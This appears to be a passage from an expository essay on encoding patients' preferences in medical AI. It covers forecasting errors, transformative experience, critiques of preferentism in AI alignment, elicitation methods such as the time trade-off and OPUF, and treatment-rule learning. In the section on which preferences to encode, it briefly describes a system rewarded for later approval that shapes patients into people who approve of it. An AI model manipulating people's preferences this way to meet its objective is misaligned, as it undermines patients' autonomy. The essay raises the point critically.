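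Ruth's own guess of 4 may be too low as well, because people tend to overestimate how much an event will change their happiness. Part of this error may depend on which feelings they are asked to predict. In experiments about an election result and an exam grade, people accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the event, and overestimated only when they predicted how they would feel in general. Ruth could be right that she will hate being unable to walk whenever she thinks about it, but overestimate how often she will think about it.

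Such errors could distort the weights in an objective. *Sick but satisfied* notes that mobility problems feature prominently in people's stated preferences between health states, whereas poor mental health has the largest effect on life satisfaction. A system that used stated preferences would therefore do more to protect mobility, and less to protect mental health, than one that used life satisfaction. Weights based on satisfaction also depend on which measure of it researchers use, so it is not a neutral standard either.

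### Changes that nobody can value in advance

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) poses a more radical challenge, which Villiger (2024) sets out step by step in a work of the same title. To choose rationally by expected utility, Ruth has to put a value on each outcome. The value of life without walking depends partly on what it is like to live it. Paul argues that people can judge this only by imagining it, and that they cannot imagine a kind of experience they have never had. Ruth therefore cannot assign a value to that outcome. The experience may also change what she cares about, so she would have to decide whether her present or later preferences should count.

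Many philosophers reply that Ruth has other ways to find out. She can ask people who have lost the use of their legs, or build on her memory of six weeks with a broken ankle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* says that such replies are least convincing for extreme changes, such as losing a sense. There is some evidence that the problem is one of degree. *Transformative experiences, cognitive modelling and affective forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2024) found that people predicted their feelings about transformative events no worse than their feelings about other events. They overestimated the effect of both.

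The encyclopedia credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with the point that other people's reports may not apply to a particular patient. Even if 70% of people who lose the ability to walk later call their lives good, Ruth can take 70% as her own chance of doing so only if she knows she is not an exception, and as a lifelong hill walker she may well be one.

If Paul is right, patients may also be unable to give informed consent to a transformative treatment, because consent requires relevant beliefs about its consequences. That would cast doubt on consent to much major surgery, which suggests that the standard is too strict. But better information about life in a wheelchair would still not settle which preferences should count. Ruth might refuse the operation now even though she would be glad of it three years later, and neither preference has to rest on a mistake.

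### Preferences that form when someone asks

Ruth may have no preference until her doctor asks for one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. In their model, a person assesses the options by each value separately, tries to combine the assessments into one ranking, and then decides.

Suppose Ruth cannot choose between the drugs and the operation, and the surgeon then tells her that the operation would give her one more month than he had thought. If she had been indifferent, the extra month should make her prefer the operation. If she still cannot choose, she has what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap, meaning that she doesn't prefer either option but doesn't consider them equal either. Assigning a single utility number to each option cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

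A newly formed preference can still be worth following. One that Ruth reaches after a week of talking to her family and to wheelchair users is better evidence of what she values than an answer on a form in the waiting room. The older cancer patients who ranked survival first on one questionnaire and quality of life above it on another may have been working out their views as they answered.

### Hausman's case against preferences

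Daniel Hausman thinks health economists should stop using preferences to value states of health. In his 2012 essay, he argues that people's preferences among these states do not always match what would be best for them, or even what they think would be best.

Hausman also rejects the alternative of valuing states of health by their effect on welfare. When people adapt to paraplegia, their welfare improves while their physical health stays much the same. If welfare were the measure, we would have to say either that paraplegia is not a significant disability for them or that they cannot live excellent lives. He thinks both are false. In his view, health also matters because it gives people opportunities and control over their lives, and these are valuable beyond their effect on welfare.

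*Valuing Health* (Hausman, 2015) proposes a public measure based on how much a state of health limits people's activities and how much suffering it involves. *Preferences as fairness judgments* explains that, for Hausman, an individual wants to know whether she can still do the things that matter to her, while a liberal state should consider the range of worthwhile activities open to its population.

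This measure would suit programs that guide public spending better than programs that recommend treatment for individual patients. A spending program could use it to avoid penalising people who have adapted well, since their limitations would still count. But a program that used it to recommend Ruth's treatment would count the loss of walking heavily even if she did not care about walking. The measure also still requires value judgements, because someone must decide which activities are worthwhile and how much suffering is as bad as a given limitation.

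### The case against preferences in AI alignment

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the field's dominant approach, which they call preferentist, wrongly treats preferences as the basic thing a system should serve. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that a preference ordering shows that someone ranks A above B, but not whether the reason is a deep value, social pressure or an addiction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods of training language models treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

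Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept numerical rewards for narrow tasks without sharp dilemmas, such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Ruth's decision is narrow but is a sharp dilemma, so a fixed exchange rate between years and walking would be doubtful even by this fairly lenient test.

They propose instead that a system should follow standards suited to its role. A good assistant would not assume it knew Ruth's values for certain. If she found the two treatments impossible to compare, it would help her understand them without pretending to know which was best. It would also leave room for her values to change without pushing them in a particular direction.

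This proposal suits a chatbot that talks to patients better than it suits the AI Clinician, which chose drug doses every four hours for people who were often too ill to talk. A dosing program needs some way to rank its options, and a description of a good assistant doesn't provide one. Preferences still matter a lot in the proposal, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must learn what each user wants. But the assistant would use this knowledge to help the patient decide, while a preferentist system would try to maximise a score.

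### Autonomy

There is a reason to follow Ruth's preference even if it is a poor guide to her welfare. It is her body and her life, and a competent adult may generally refuse treatment that would benefit her. A doctor who respects a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion need not believe the refusal is good for the patient.

In *Valuing Health*, Zameska (2019) distinguishes the "ethical view", on which following preferences shows respect for persons, from the "evidential view", on which preferences are a guide to well-being. Zameska opposes the ethical view as a basis for valuing health. The view is certainly difficult to apply there, because averaging thousands of survey answers does not let any patient decide about her own body.

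Respect for autonomy is not enough to show that a system should satisfy patients' preferences as far as possible. Suppose a program correctly predicts that Ruth would choose the drugs, and the hospital starts them without asking her. She gets what she prefers, but she did not make the decision. Autonomy also supports refusals more strongly than demands, since the right to refuse an operation does not include a right to receive one. And it gives little guidance when two patients need the same organ, because following one patient's choice leaves the other without a transplant.

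### Which preferences to encode

A designer who wants to use preferences still has to choose which ones, and Ruth's case could come out differently under each choice.

| Preferences | What the system would use for Ruth | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Her first answer, which favours the drugs | She may believe something false or have made up an answer on the spot |
| Informed | Her answer after she learns how wheelchair users live | Whoever selects the facts can steer her |
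| Revealed | Choices that she or similar patients made in the past | The choices also reflect doctors' advice, cost and habit |
| Later | Her likely view some years after treatment | It may overrule what she wants now |

Later preferences have the advantage of drawing on experience, but they are a flawed objective because the treatment can shape them. Three years on, Ruth might be glad she had the operation, or equally glad she chose the drugs, so either treatment would meet the objective. A system rewarded for later approval would also favour treatments that change patients into people who approve of them, whether or not the change was good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that using current preferences does not remove this danger, since a system can shift those too.

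When a patient can take part in the decision, her informed preferences are the best guide, because they are better evidence of her welfare than her first answer and following them leaves the decision with her. She should hear about the experiences of people who have lived with each outcome, including those who did not adapt. If she still cannot rank the treatments, the system should present both without a recommendation. A program that never communicates with the patient can use only a guess about her preferences, and that guess cannot be justified as her own choice.

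## How can a patient's trade-offs be measured?

A program that compares treatments needs patients' preferences as numbers. Knowing that walking matters a lot to a patient isn't enough to determine whether to recommend four years of walking or six years in a wheelchair. Most methods of elicitation, or finding out what people prefer, derive these numbers from what a person would give up to get something else.

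### Risking death or giving up years

Tom, an invented patient, has painful arthritis. In the standard gamble, he chooses between staying as he is for certain and taking an imaginary treatment that will either restore him to full health or kill him at once. He accepts the treatment if the chance of full health is 99% and refuses it if the chance is 50%. The interviewer varies the chance until Tom finds the two options equally good, which happens at 85%. Full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, so the gamble has a utility of 0.85 (0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0), and so does Tom's present state. The software used in *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* shows the risk as a grid of 100 faces, with one face blackened for each percentage point.

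In the time trade-off, Tom gives up years instead of taking a risk. He compares ten years with arthritis to a shorter time in full health, and the interviewer varies the shorter time until he finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, the utility of his state is 7/10, or 0.70.

Tom's two answers may be consistent. Dividing 7 by 10 assumes that every year is worth the same to him. Suppose instead that the value of survival to him grows with the square root of its length. Ten years at utility u are then worth u × √10, and seven healthy years are worth √7, so u is √0.7, or about 0.84, which is close to the result of the gamble. Discounting, which means caring less about years that are further away, has a similar effect. In both cases, Tom gives up the last three years readily because they matter less to him, so dividing 7 by 10 makes his arthritis look worse than he finds it.

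Attitudes to risk affect the results of the standard gamble. A man who minds arthritis as much as Tom does, but dreads sudden death, might refuse any risk above 5% and get a utility of 0.95. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale* describes a related problem with the time trade-off, which is that many people won't give up any life expectancy to be rid of a mild condition. They get a score of 1, the same as for full health, although they would still rather not have the condition.

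*QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) tested whether such attitudes explain the gap between the two methods. (A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life multiplied by the utility of the person's health during it.) The two methods gave significantly different values for the same three health states. The differences were no longer significant after the researchers corrected the values for how much people valued extra years, their tendency to misjudge probabilities, and loss aversion (minding a loss more than one welcomes an equal gain).

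These corrections require extra work that few clinics would have time for. In *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022), 150 people had to complete further tasks after the main ones. Correction also isn't always right. Tom's fear of sudden death distorts his answers if a researcher wants to know how bad arthritis is, but if he is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, he wants the decision to take that fear into account.

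### Choosing between treatments

In a discrete choice experiment, like the one at the Dutch fair, respondents only have to choose between options, without finding a point of indifference. The theory, which *Quantifying patient preferences for inpatient pharmacist consultation* sets out, divides the utility of each option into two parts. One part, V, depends on the option's features. The other is random and covers everything the researchers don't observe, including lapses of attention. Under the usual assumption about the random part, the probability that someone chooses option A over option B is

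P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

where exp(V) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power V. This is the logit model. If V is the same for both options, the probability is 50%, and it moves towards 0% or 100% as the difference grows.

An invented survey shows how researchers can calculate the weights from people's answers. Respondents choose between living independently for one year and living in a nursing home for three years, and 60% choose independence. According to the formula, the difference in V is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.4. The weight of independence is therefore about 0.4 more than the weight of two extra years. Researchers can't calculate both weights from one question, so they ask another, in which the nursing-home option offers six years. Only 31% choose independence this time. Since ln(31/69) is about −0.8, the weight of independence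 is about 0.8 less than the weight of five extra years.

Between the two questions, three more years made a difference of 1.2, so each year has a weight of 0.4. Independence then has a weight of 1.2, so a typical respondent would give up three years of life to keep it. Real experiments involve more features and many more questions, so a computer searches for the weights that make the observed answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation.

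### Real disagreement or error

The 60% in the first question could mean that everyone has the same mild preference for independence and chooses it six times out of ten, or that 60% of people always choose it and 40% never do. One set of weights would suit everyone in the first case but would be wrong for many people in the second.

Asking the same people again can distinguish the two cases. If everyone wavers, only 52% will give the same answer twice (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If their preferences are fixed, all of them will.

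The simplest logit model gives all respondents the same weights, so it treats any disagreement between them as random. A mixed logit model lets the weights vary from person to person and estimates both their average and their spread. *Valuing SF-6Dv2 Using a Discrete Choice Experiment in a General Population* takes a significant spread as evidence that people's weights really differ. A latent class model, like the one in the Dutch survey, estimates separate weights for each of a few groups. Both models work best when each person answers several questions, because real preferences carry over from one question to the next, unlike most lapses of attention.

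However, larger weights don't always mean stronger feelings. Suppose that in a second group, 69% choose independence in the first question and 17% in the second. The same arithmetic gives weights of about 0.8 for each year and 2.4 for independence, both twice as large as the first group's. These people would still give up three years for independence. Their weights may be larger because they feel more strongly or because they answer more consistently.

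Researchers can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right. A fuller version of the formula has μ × V in place of V, where μ, the scale parameter, is larger when the random part is smaller. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* shows that the scale multiplies all of a person's weights by the same amount, so researchers can estimate only the products from the answers. They usually set the scale to 1. Ratios, such as three years for independence, are safe to compare because the scale cancels out. But a designer who averaged the raw weights of different people would give more influence to those who answered most consistently.

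In *Preference heterogeneity in health valuation*, Karim, Craig and colleagues (2023) studied 983 people in Peru, who each made 34 choices. To try to separate what people preferred from how consistently they answered, their model sorted people by their weights and, separately, by how random their answers were. They found three groups with different weights. The first (33% of respondents) cared most about quality of life, the second (27%) cared most about length of life, and the third (40%) fell in between. On a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead, the worst state of health had a value of −2.11 in the first group, 0.36 in the second and −0.38 in the third.

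The number of groups is less certain than the disagreement, because the researchers didn't have enough data to fit a model with more than three. Critics also doubt that this kind of model can separate people's preferences from how consistently they choose. Karim and colleagues tried to address this by using different information to predict each, but none of their predictors of consistency was statistically significant.

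### Ranking and rating

Discrete choice experiments collect little information from each person, so they need many participants. *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (Schneider, Devlin and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that valuing the states in one common health questionnaire takes about 1,000 people. A doctor with one patient needs another method, and the quickest is to have the patient rate or rank the outcomes.

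Ratings are of little use if people can give everything a high score. In the English survey of people with several long-term conditions, the median scores for the four outcomes ranged from 87 to 98. If a designer turned these into weights that add up to 100%, they would range only from 23% to 26%. Most respondents had given tied scores or left one out, so the similar weights wouldn't show that they valued the outcomes almost equally. From the figures that Sathanapally and colleagues report, 70% of these respondents agreed that the tool was easy to complete, compared with 65% of those who ranked all four outcomes.

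Making people rank the outcomes prevents ties but doesn't show how much more one outcome matters than another. For the woman with a heart condition who had to choose between an operation and tablets, the operation scores higher only if her weight on survival is above 0.6. If she ranks survival first, her weight could be 0.8, which favours the operation, or 0.55, which favours the tablets.

Rankings can also change when people repeat them. *Health outcome prioritization to elicit preferences of older persons* (2011) describes a test of Fried's four-outcome tool with 81 people aged 65 or over. Interviewers judged that 73% had a good or excellent understanding of it. But when people repeated the task, agreement about which outcome mattered most or least was only fair to poor for most of the outcomes, with scores ranging from 0.28 to a perfect 1.

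### Building a personal utility function

A personal utility function is a formula for the value one person places on each health state that a questionnaire can describe. In *A new method for valuing health*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018) built these functions through face-to-face interviews with 76 people, who could reflect on and change their answers during sessions of up to 90 minutes. In *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool*, Schneider, van Hout and colleagues (2022) turned the method into an online survey that takes about seven minutes.

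OPUF is often used with the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that describes health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each dimension has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 3,125 possible states. Respondents value the parts of these states separately, and the program combines them. An invented patient, Anna, might answer as follows:

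1. **Weighting the dimensions.** Anna decides which improvement from the worst level to the best would matter most to her. She chooses mobility, which gets 100 points, and then gives 90 to pain, 80 to self-care, 70 to usual activities and 60 to anxiety. The total is 400, so mobility has a quarter of the weight.
2. **Rating the levels.** On a scale from 100 for no problems to 0 for extreme problems, she places slight problems at 80, moderate at 50 and severe at 20. Moderate problems therefore count half as much as extreme ones.
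3. **Placing death on the scale.** Anna would rather be dead than in the worst state. The program searches for a better state that she finds as bad as being dead, and arrives at extreme problems with everything except self-care, where she has none.

That last state includes 80% of the possible loss of health, because self-care has the other 20% of the weight. Its value has to be 0, so the program divides all the losses by 0.8. Being unable to walk, with no other problems, then lowers the value by 0.31 (0.25 ÷ 0.8), to 0.69. The worst state has a value of −0.25.

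Another patient, Ben, gives the same answers as Anna in the first two steps but prefers the worst state to death, placing it a fifth of the way from being dead to full health. The program therefore multiplies his losses by 0.8, which gives being unable to walk a value of 0.80. Suppose both patients can choose either six years without walking or four and a half years in full health. Because they place death differently, the six years are worth 4.1 healthy years to Anna, who should choose the shorter life, and 4.8 to Ben, who should choose the longer one.

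### Individual values in Britain and South Africa

Schneider and colleagues (2024) used OPUF with 874 British adults. To check the results, they also asked participants to make three choices between health states that played no part in building their functions. The functions predicted 78% of these choices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 82% when a person's function gave the two states very different values and 68% when the values were close. Even a perfect method would get some choices wrong, because people change their minds. The team cites an analysis of 16 sets of choice data in which, on average, only 70% of respondents chose the same option when a question was repeated.

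The values varied widely. The worst state was worse than being dead for 61% of respondents, and its value ranged from −9.42 to 1, with an average of −0.37. Age, sex, education, income, religion, having children, current health and experience of illness together explained only about 8% of the differences between people's functions. However, the respondents were mostly healthy and only 3% were 70 or over, so the study can't show how far older patients differ.

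Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L*, found a sharper division. Of 61 people interviewed, 23 (38%) preferred being dead to the worst state, while 38 (62%) preferred the worst state or were indifferent. The researchers could build functions for 60 people, nearly all of whom fell into two groups. One group gave values between 0.5 and 1 to a sample of states from mild to severe, while the other group's values ranged from 0.5 down to −1. Only one person fell between the groups, and the average function closely matched that person's, so an objective based on the average would fit almost nobody else.

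The average also depended heavily on how the researchers treated extreme answers. When they set a lower limit of −1 on each person's value, the average for the worst state rose from −1.6 to 0.05.

Moolla and colleagues can't rule out that misunderstandings caused some of the division, which earlier OPUF studies in Europe hadn't found. In a pilot study, 14 of 20 people gave illogical ratings, such as rating slight problems as worse than moderate ones. Clearer wording and more training for interviewers greatly reduced these errors.

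### Misunderstood questions and changed answers

For *How well do participants understand the questions asked*, Peasgood, Devlin and colleagues (2025) had 27 people think aloud as they completed an OPUF survey with nine dimensions of health and wellbeing. Eighteen of them misunderstood at least one task so badly that their answers couldn't reflect their preferences. Fifteen had serious trouble rating the levels, and 13 had serious trouble placing death on the scale. Some read a scale backwards, and others answered about their current health instead of the imagined problem. Nobody seriously misunderstood the simple choice between the worst state and being dead, although five people took it as a question about euthanasia.

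Answers to a similar survey were also unstable. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* (Moolla, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), 220 Germans completed the survey twice, two weeks apart. Only 42% ranked the same dimension first both times. Patients with diabetes or rheumatic disease were less consistent than the general public (39% compared with 49%), though they were also older.

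Respondents were moderately consistent in choosing between the worst state and being dead, with an agreement score of 0.64. But the number that fixed each person's scale relative to death had a reliability of only 0.12, where 1 is perfect. Anna and Ben differed only in that number, and the difference changed which treatment suited them.

The group averages hardly changed, because individual errors largely cancel out. OPUF can therefore give a reliable average for a population but an unreliable result for a single patient. People seem to handle simple choices better than numerical ratings, but each choice provides less information, so a system that relied on choices would have to ask more questions.

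Peasgood and colleagues recommend having an interviewer guide people through the tasks. *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* proposes using a modified version of OPUF in consultations, where this guidance would be easier to arrange. That version is so far a prototype for a clinical trial.

### Framing and burden

Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Devlin and colleagues think that people construct their preferences as they answer, which would explain why the way a question is framed affects the results. The Peruvian study provides unusually good evidence of this because 300 of its 1,000 original participants, selected at random, did time trade-off tasks before making their choices. Relative to the quality-of-life group, their odds of being in the middle group were about half those of the other participants, and their odds of being in the length-of-life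 group were about 0.37 times as high. Karim and colleagues suggest that the earlier tasks may have made people more familiar with health problems and with the idea that some states are worse than death. It isn't obvious which group's answers a designer should use, since people who have thought about illness may be better informed, or the tasks may only have drawn their attention to it.

The length of time in the question also affects the answer. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) had members of the British public value three states of osteoarthritis, using either ten years or their own life expectancy. Utilities tended to be lower with life expectancy. This is a problem for the time trade-off. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* points out that the method requires the value of a state not to depend on how long it lasts. For an individual patient,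 it makes sense to use a period close to how long the patient is likely to live.

Some methods are also harder or more upsetting to use than others. *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* (Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann, 2025) compared five methods in an online survey from Munich. Participants imagined having a severe, progressive disease and considered treatments that differed in effectiveness, side effects and how they were taken. In direct weighting, people divided 100 points between these features. In best-worst scaling, they picked the most and least important features. In PAPRIKA, they made repeated choices between two treatments that differed in two features, such as a more effective monthly infusion and a less effective daily pill.

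The participants then rated each method from 1 (don't agree at all) to 5 (fully agree):

| Method | I could express which treatment I prefer | Too complex | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPRIKA | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Standard gamble | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Time trade-off | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Direct weighting | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Best-worst scaling | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Participants found direct weighting and best-worst scaling the simplest methods but the least able to express what they wanted. In written comments, three called the standard gamble and time trade-off too theoretical or psychologically burdensome. Seven wrote that a doctor would still need to be involved in the decision.

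These ratings probably make all the methods look easier than they would be in a clinic. Only 123 of the 258 people who started the survey finished it, and Fusiak and colleagues excluded the rest, including anyone who gave up because the tasks were too hard. Of those who finished, 60% had a university degree. The researchers also didn't test which method measured preferences most accurately, so PAPRIKA's high ratings show that people liked using it, but not that a system should rely on the weights it produces.

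## Can a system use each patient's own weights instead of an average?

Individual weights are hard to measure well, so a designer might prefer to use one average set for everyone. The Dutch survey gives an idea of what patients could lose as a result. Suppose a patient must choose between two treatments that differ in only two respects. Treatment L gives two years of life in a nursing home, and treatment F gives six months of independent life. Adding up the coefficients that Hanewinkel and colleagues report gives the difference in utility, which is positive if L is better and negative if F is better.

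| Respondents | Two years instead of six months | Nursing home instead of independence | L minus F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group (22.4%) | +1.621 | −0.961 | +0.66 |
| Larger group (77.6%) | +0.324 | −1.498 | −1.17 |
| Everyone together | +0.456 | −1.189 | −0.73 |

A system that used the combined weights for all respondents would recommend F to every patient, although about a fifth of respondents belong to a group that leans towards L.

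That fifth is a rough figure. Under the logit model, 66% of the smaller group's choices and 24% of the larger group's would be for L. The share of respondents who really prefer L is 22% if the variation within each group is all error, and 33% if it is all real disagreement. The smaller group's preference is also uncertain. The published p-values imply a standard error of roughly 0.8 for the difference of +0.66 (assuming the errors in the two coefficients are independent), so the true difference could be negative. And if L meant relying on care from others instead of living in a nursing home, this group would be indifferent between L and F under the same coefficients. That implies the group finds help at home harder to accept than a nursing home, which few people would, so the estimates for this group are probably imprecise.

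### How much patients lose

In *Decision Analysis Using Individual Patient Preferences to Determine Optimal Treatment*, Sommers, Beard and colleagues (2007) estimated the loss for men in the Boston area with prostate cancer that had not spread. They used time trade-off answers from 156 men who had not yet been treated. A computer model then estimated each man's quality-adjusted life expectancy with surgery, external radiation, radioactive implants or watchful waiting.

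For 30% of the men, the best treatment differed from the best one for a man with the same clinical features but average preferences. These men would each lose 0.13 QALYs, or about a month and a half of full health, if their treatment were based on average preferences. Averaged over all 156 men, the loss is about two weeks each.

Preferences mattered much more for some tumours than for others. For a 60-year-old with a high-risk tumour and average preferences, surgery and external radiation gave 9.6 and 9.9 QALYs, while implants and watchful waiting gave 7.5. Nobody in the sample had preferences that would reverse this. For an 80-year-old with a low-risk tumour, all four options gave between 6.2 and 6.5 QALYs, so a modest difference in preferences could change which ranked highest. When treatments are this close, most patients lose little from the wrong choice, though a man with unusual preferences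 could lose much more.

These estimates assume that the men's answers reflected their real preferences. Twenty-six of them would not give up any time to avoid any of the conditions described, even metastatic cancer. Some may have wanted to live as long as possible whatever the side effects, but others may just have been unwilling to trade away years in a questionnaire. Much of the recurrence data also predates routine PSA testing, so the 30% figure may not apply to patients today.

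In *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, Basu and Meltzer (2007) estimated such losses in dollars. Their measure, the expected value of individualised care, is the average benefit when each patient gets the treatment best for him, minus the average benefit when everyone gets the treatment that is best on average. For 65-year-old Americans with prostate cancer, it came to about $70 million a year, while identifying the treatment that was most cost-effective on average was worth $0.7 million a year.

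The $70 million is a potential gain, and doctors who already ask patients what they want may be achieving some of it. Basu and Meltzer found that the gain almost disappeared when decisions ignored the treatments' relative costs. A fully insured patient has reason to choose a treatment that suits him slightly better even if it costs far more, and the extra spending can cancel out the benefit.

*The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* concludes that this value is particularly informative when it is close to zero. When it is that low, a designer has little reason to collect individual weights.

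### Applying the weights last

Most treatment programs combine outcomes into one reward before they start learning. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual components as survival, recovery time and scores for how sick the patient is. Once the program has learned from a combined reward, a doctor cannot simply put in a different patient's weights. The alternative is to keep the outcomes as a vector, a list with a separate score for each, and combine them only when a particular patient needs a decision.

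Suppose treatment 1 scores 0.7 for efficacy (how well it works) and 0.3 for tolerability (how easy it is to live with), while treatment 2 scores 0.5 and 0.8. If w is a patient's weight on efficacy, the two treatments are equally good when

0.7w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w)

which gives w = 5/7, or about 0.71. Nora, whose weight is 0.8, should have treatment 1, which scores 0.62 for her against 0.56. Hugo, whose weight is 0.5, should have treatment 2, which scores 0.65 for him against 0.50.

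The system does not need Hugo's exact weight, because any weight below 0.71 leads to the same recommendation. Unreliable individual answers are therefore less of a problem for patients whose weights are far from the switching point.

If Hugo has to choose only once, between two treatments, he may not need weights. A doctor could show him both lists of scores and ask which he prefers. Weights are more useful when a patient has many treatments to compare or when one decision affects the next.

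In a series of decisions, the best first treatment depends on what will follow it, and what should follow depends on the patient's weights. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, solve the problem for all possible weights at once. At the last decision, each treatment's total score forms a straight line when plotted against the weight, and the best achievable score at any weight is on whichever line is highest there. The program finds the weights at which the best treatment changes, then works backwards through the earlier decisions, keeping a solution for every weight.

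One of their illustrations has four treatments with scores on two outcomes. The last column follows from the scores.

| Treatment | First outcome | Second outcome | Best if the weight on the second outcome is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | below 0.43 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | between 0.43 and 0.75 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | above 0.75 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | never best |

A doctor can drop treatment D without asking the patient anything, because B is better on both outcomes. A patient whose weight is close to 0.43 can see that A and B suit her about equally well, so she might choose by cost or by how often she would have to take each drug.

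Lizotte and colleagues used the method to build an example decision aid for schizophrenia, covering symptoms, weight gain and quality of life. They assume that the weight a patient gives each outcome stays the same throughout treatment, which is doubtful for a long illness.

### Recommending more than one treatment

*Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012) describes a method that doesn't use weights. A clinician only specifies how large a difference in each outcome would matter. The program recommends a single treatment if it is meaningfully better on at least one outcome and not meaningfully worse on the other. Otherwise it lists both treatments, and the doctor and patient choose.

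They tried this with data from a trial of schizophrenia drugs, counting 5 percentile points as a meaningful difference in either symptoms or body-mass index. One analysis covered 295 patients who had stopped an earlier drug because of side effects. For a typical patient, olanzapine was about 6.5 points better than the other drugs on symptoms but about 8 points worse on body-mass index, so the program listed both options for everyone.

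Another analysis covered 56 patients whose earlier drug had not worked. Clozapine was about 19 points better for symptoms and about 2 points worse for body-mass index, so the program recommended only clozapine to most patients. The program listed both options for patients with the healthiest body-mass index, who could expect a meaningful weight gain on clozapine.

Laber and colleagues also simulated patients with different preferences to compare these lists with a rule that used one fixed weight. When the treatments had meaningful effects in opposite directions for only 10% of patients, the fixed weight worked well unless it was badly wrong. At 45% or 80%, even a slightly wrong weight could do nearly as badly as a doctor who always picked the worse treatment from the list. This loss may be small, since a patient who is almost indifferent between the treatments loses little from the worse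 choice.

The lists performed steadily whatever the patients preferred, but this result depended on doctors picking the better treatment 75% of the time, a figure Laber and colleagues assumed rather than measured. In several of the surveys described earlier, doctors often misjudged what their patients wanted.

Lists can also become too long to help. To choose a first drug in the schizophrenia trial, the program considered 61,659 possible rules for the second phase and kept every first treatment that at least one of those rules supported. For the patient in the example, it kept both options. This result reflects the uncertainty but gives the patient no recommendation.

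### From a questionnaire to a treatment rule

*Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (Zhong and Wang, 2026) proposes a method that estimates patients' weights from a questionnaire and uses them to learn a rule for several stages of treatment. Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018) did something similar for a single decision between two treatments, using yes-or-no questions. APP-RL can handle more treatments and more varied answers, and it lets patients' preferences change between stages.

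Patients might rate how far they agree with certain statements, or how important certain activities are to them. The program assumes that their answers depend on a hidden number, H, which is higher for patients who care more about efficacy. For a yes-or-no question, the probability P of answering yes is given by

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + bH

where a reflects how readily people say yes in general and b reflects how much the answer depends on H. In one of the simulated questions, a is 1.27 and b is 2.96. A patient with an H of −1 says yes 16% of the time, and a patient with an H of 1 says yes 99% of the time. In another question b is only 0.16, and the same two patients say yes 56% and 64% of the time, so the answer reveals almost nothing about their preferences. The program alternates between estimating the questions' values of a and b and estimating each patient's H until the estimates settle.

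It then calculates the utility of each patient's results as

U = Φ(H) × efficacy + (1 − Φ(H)) × tolerability

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. An H of 0 gives equal weights. In Nora and Hugo's choice, the switching weight of 0.71 corresponds to an H of about 0.57.

Next, the program builds a decision tree, which sorts patients by their characteristics and ends each branch with a treatment. The program starts with the last stage of treatment. Each patient's record shows only the results of the treatment that patient received, so the program estimates the results of the other treatments from other patients' records. It divides the patients into two groups if giving the groups different treatments would raise average utility, and stops dividing when the gain becomes too small.

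The program then builds a tree for the previous stage. To evaluate an early treatment, it estimates what each patient would have gained if all the later treatments had been the best ones. It repeats this process back to the first stage.

Zhong and Wang have tested APP-RL only on simulated patients. With one stage and two treatments, it chose the right treatment for 87% of patients after learning from 300 people and for 97% after learning from 1,000. The 2018 method chose correctly for 71% and 77%. With two stages and three treatments at each, APP-RL got both decisions right for 90% to 94% of patients when the ideal rule had the form of a tree, and for 82% to 85% when it did not. These conditions were favourable because the simulated patients answered the questionnaire exactly as the program assumed.

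The one-stage simulations also cannot show whether APP-RL would treat two people differently if they differed only in what they wanted, because patients' characteristics alone determined which treatment was right. As Zhong and Wang describe it, the tree divides patients by their characteristics, and preferences affect only the utilities it is meant to raise. If Nora and Hugo have the same age and test results, they fall on the same branch. Their average utility is 0.56 for treatment 1 and 0.605 for treatment 2, so both get treatment 2, which is wrong for Nora.

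This should be easy to fix. The program could also divide patients by H, which the paper's general definition of a rule allows, or it could predict efficacy and tolerability separately and then apply each patient's weights.

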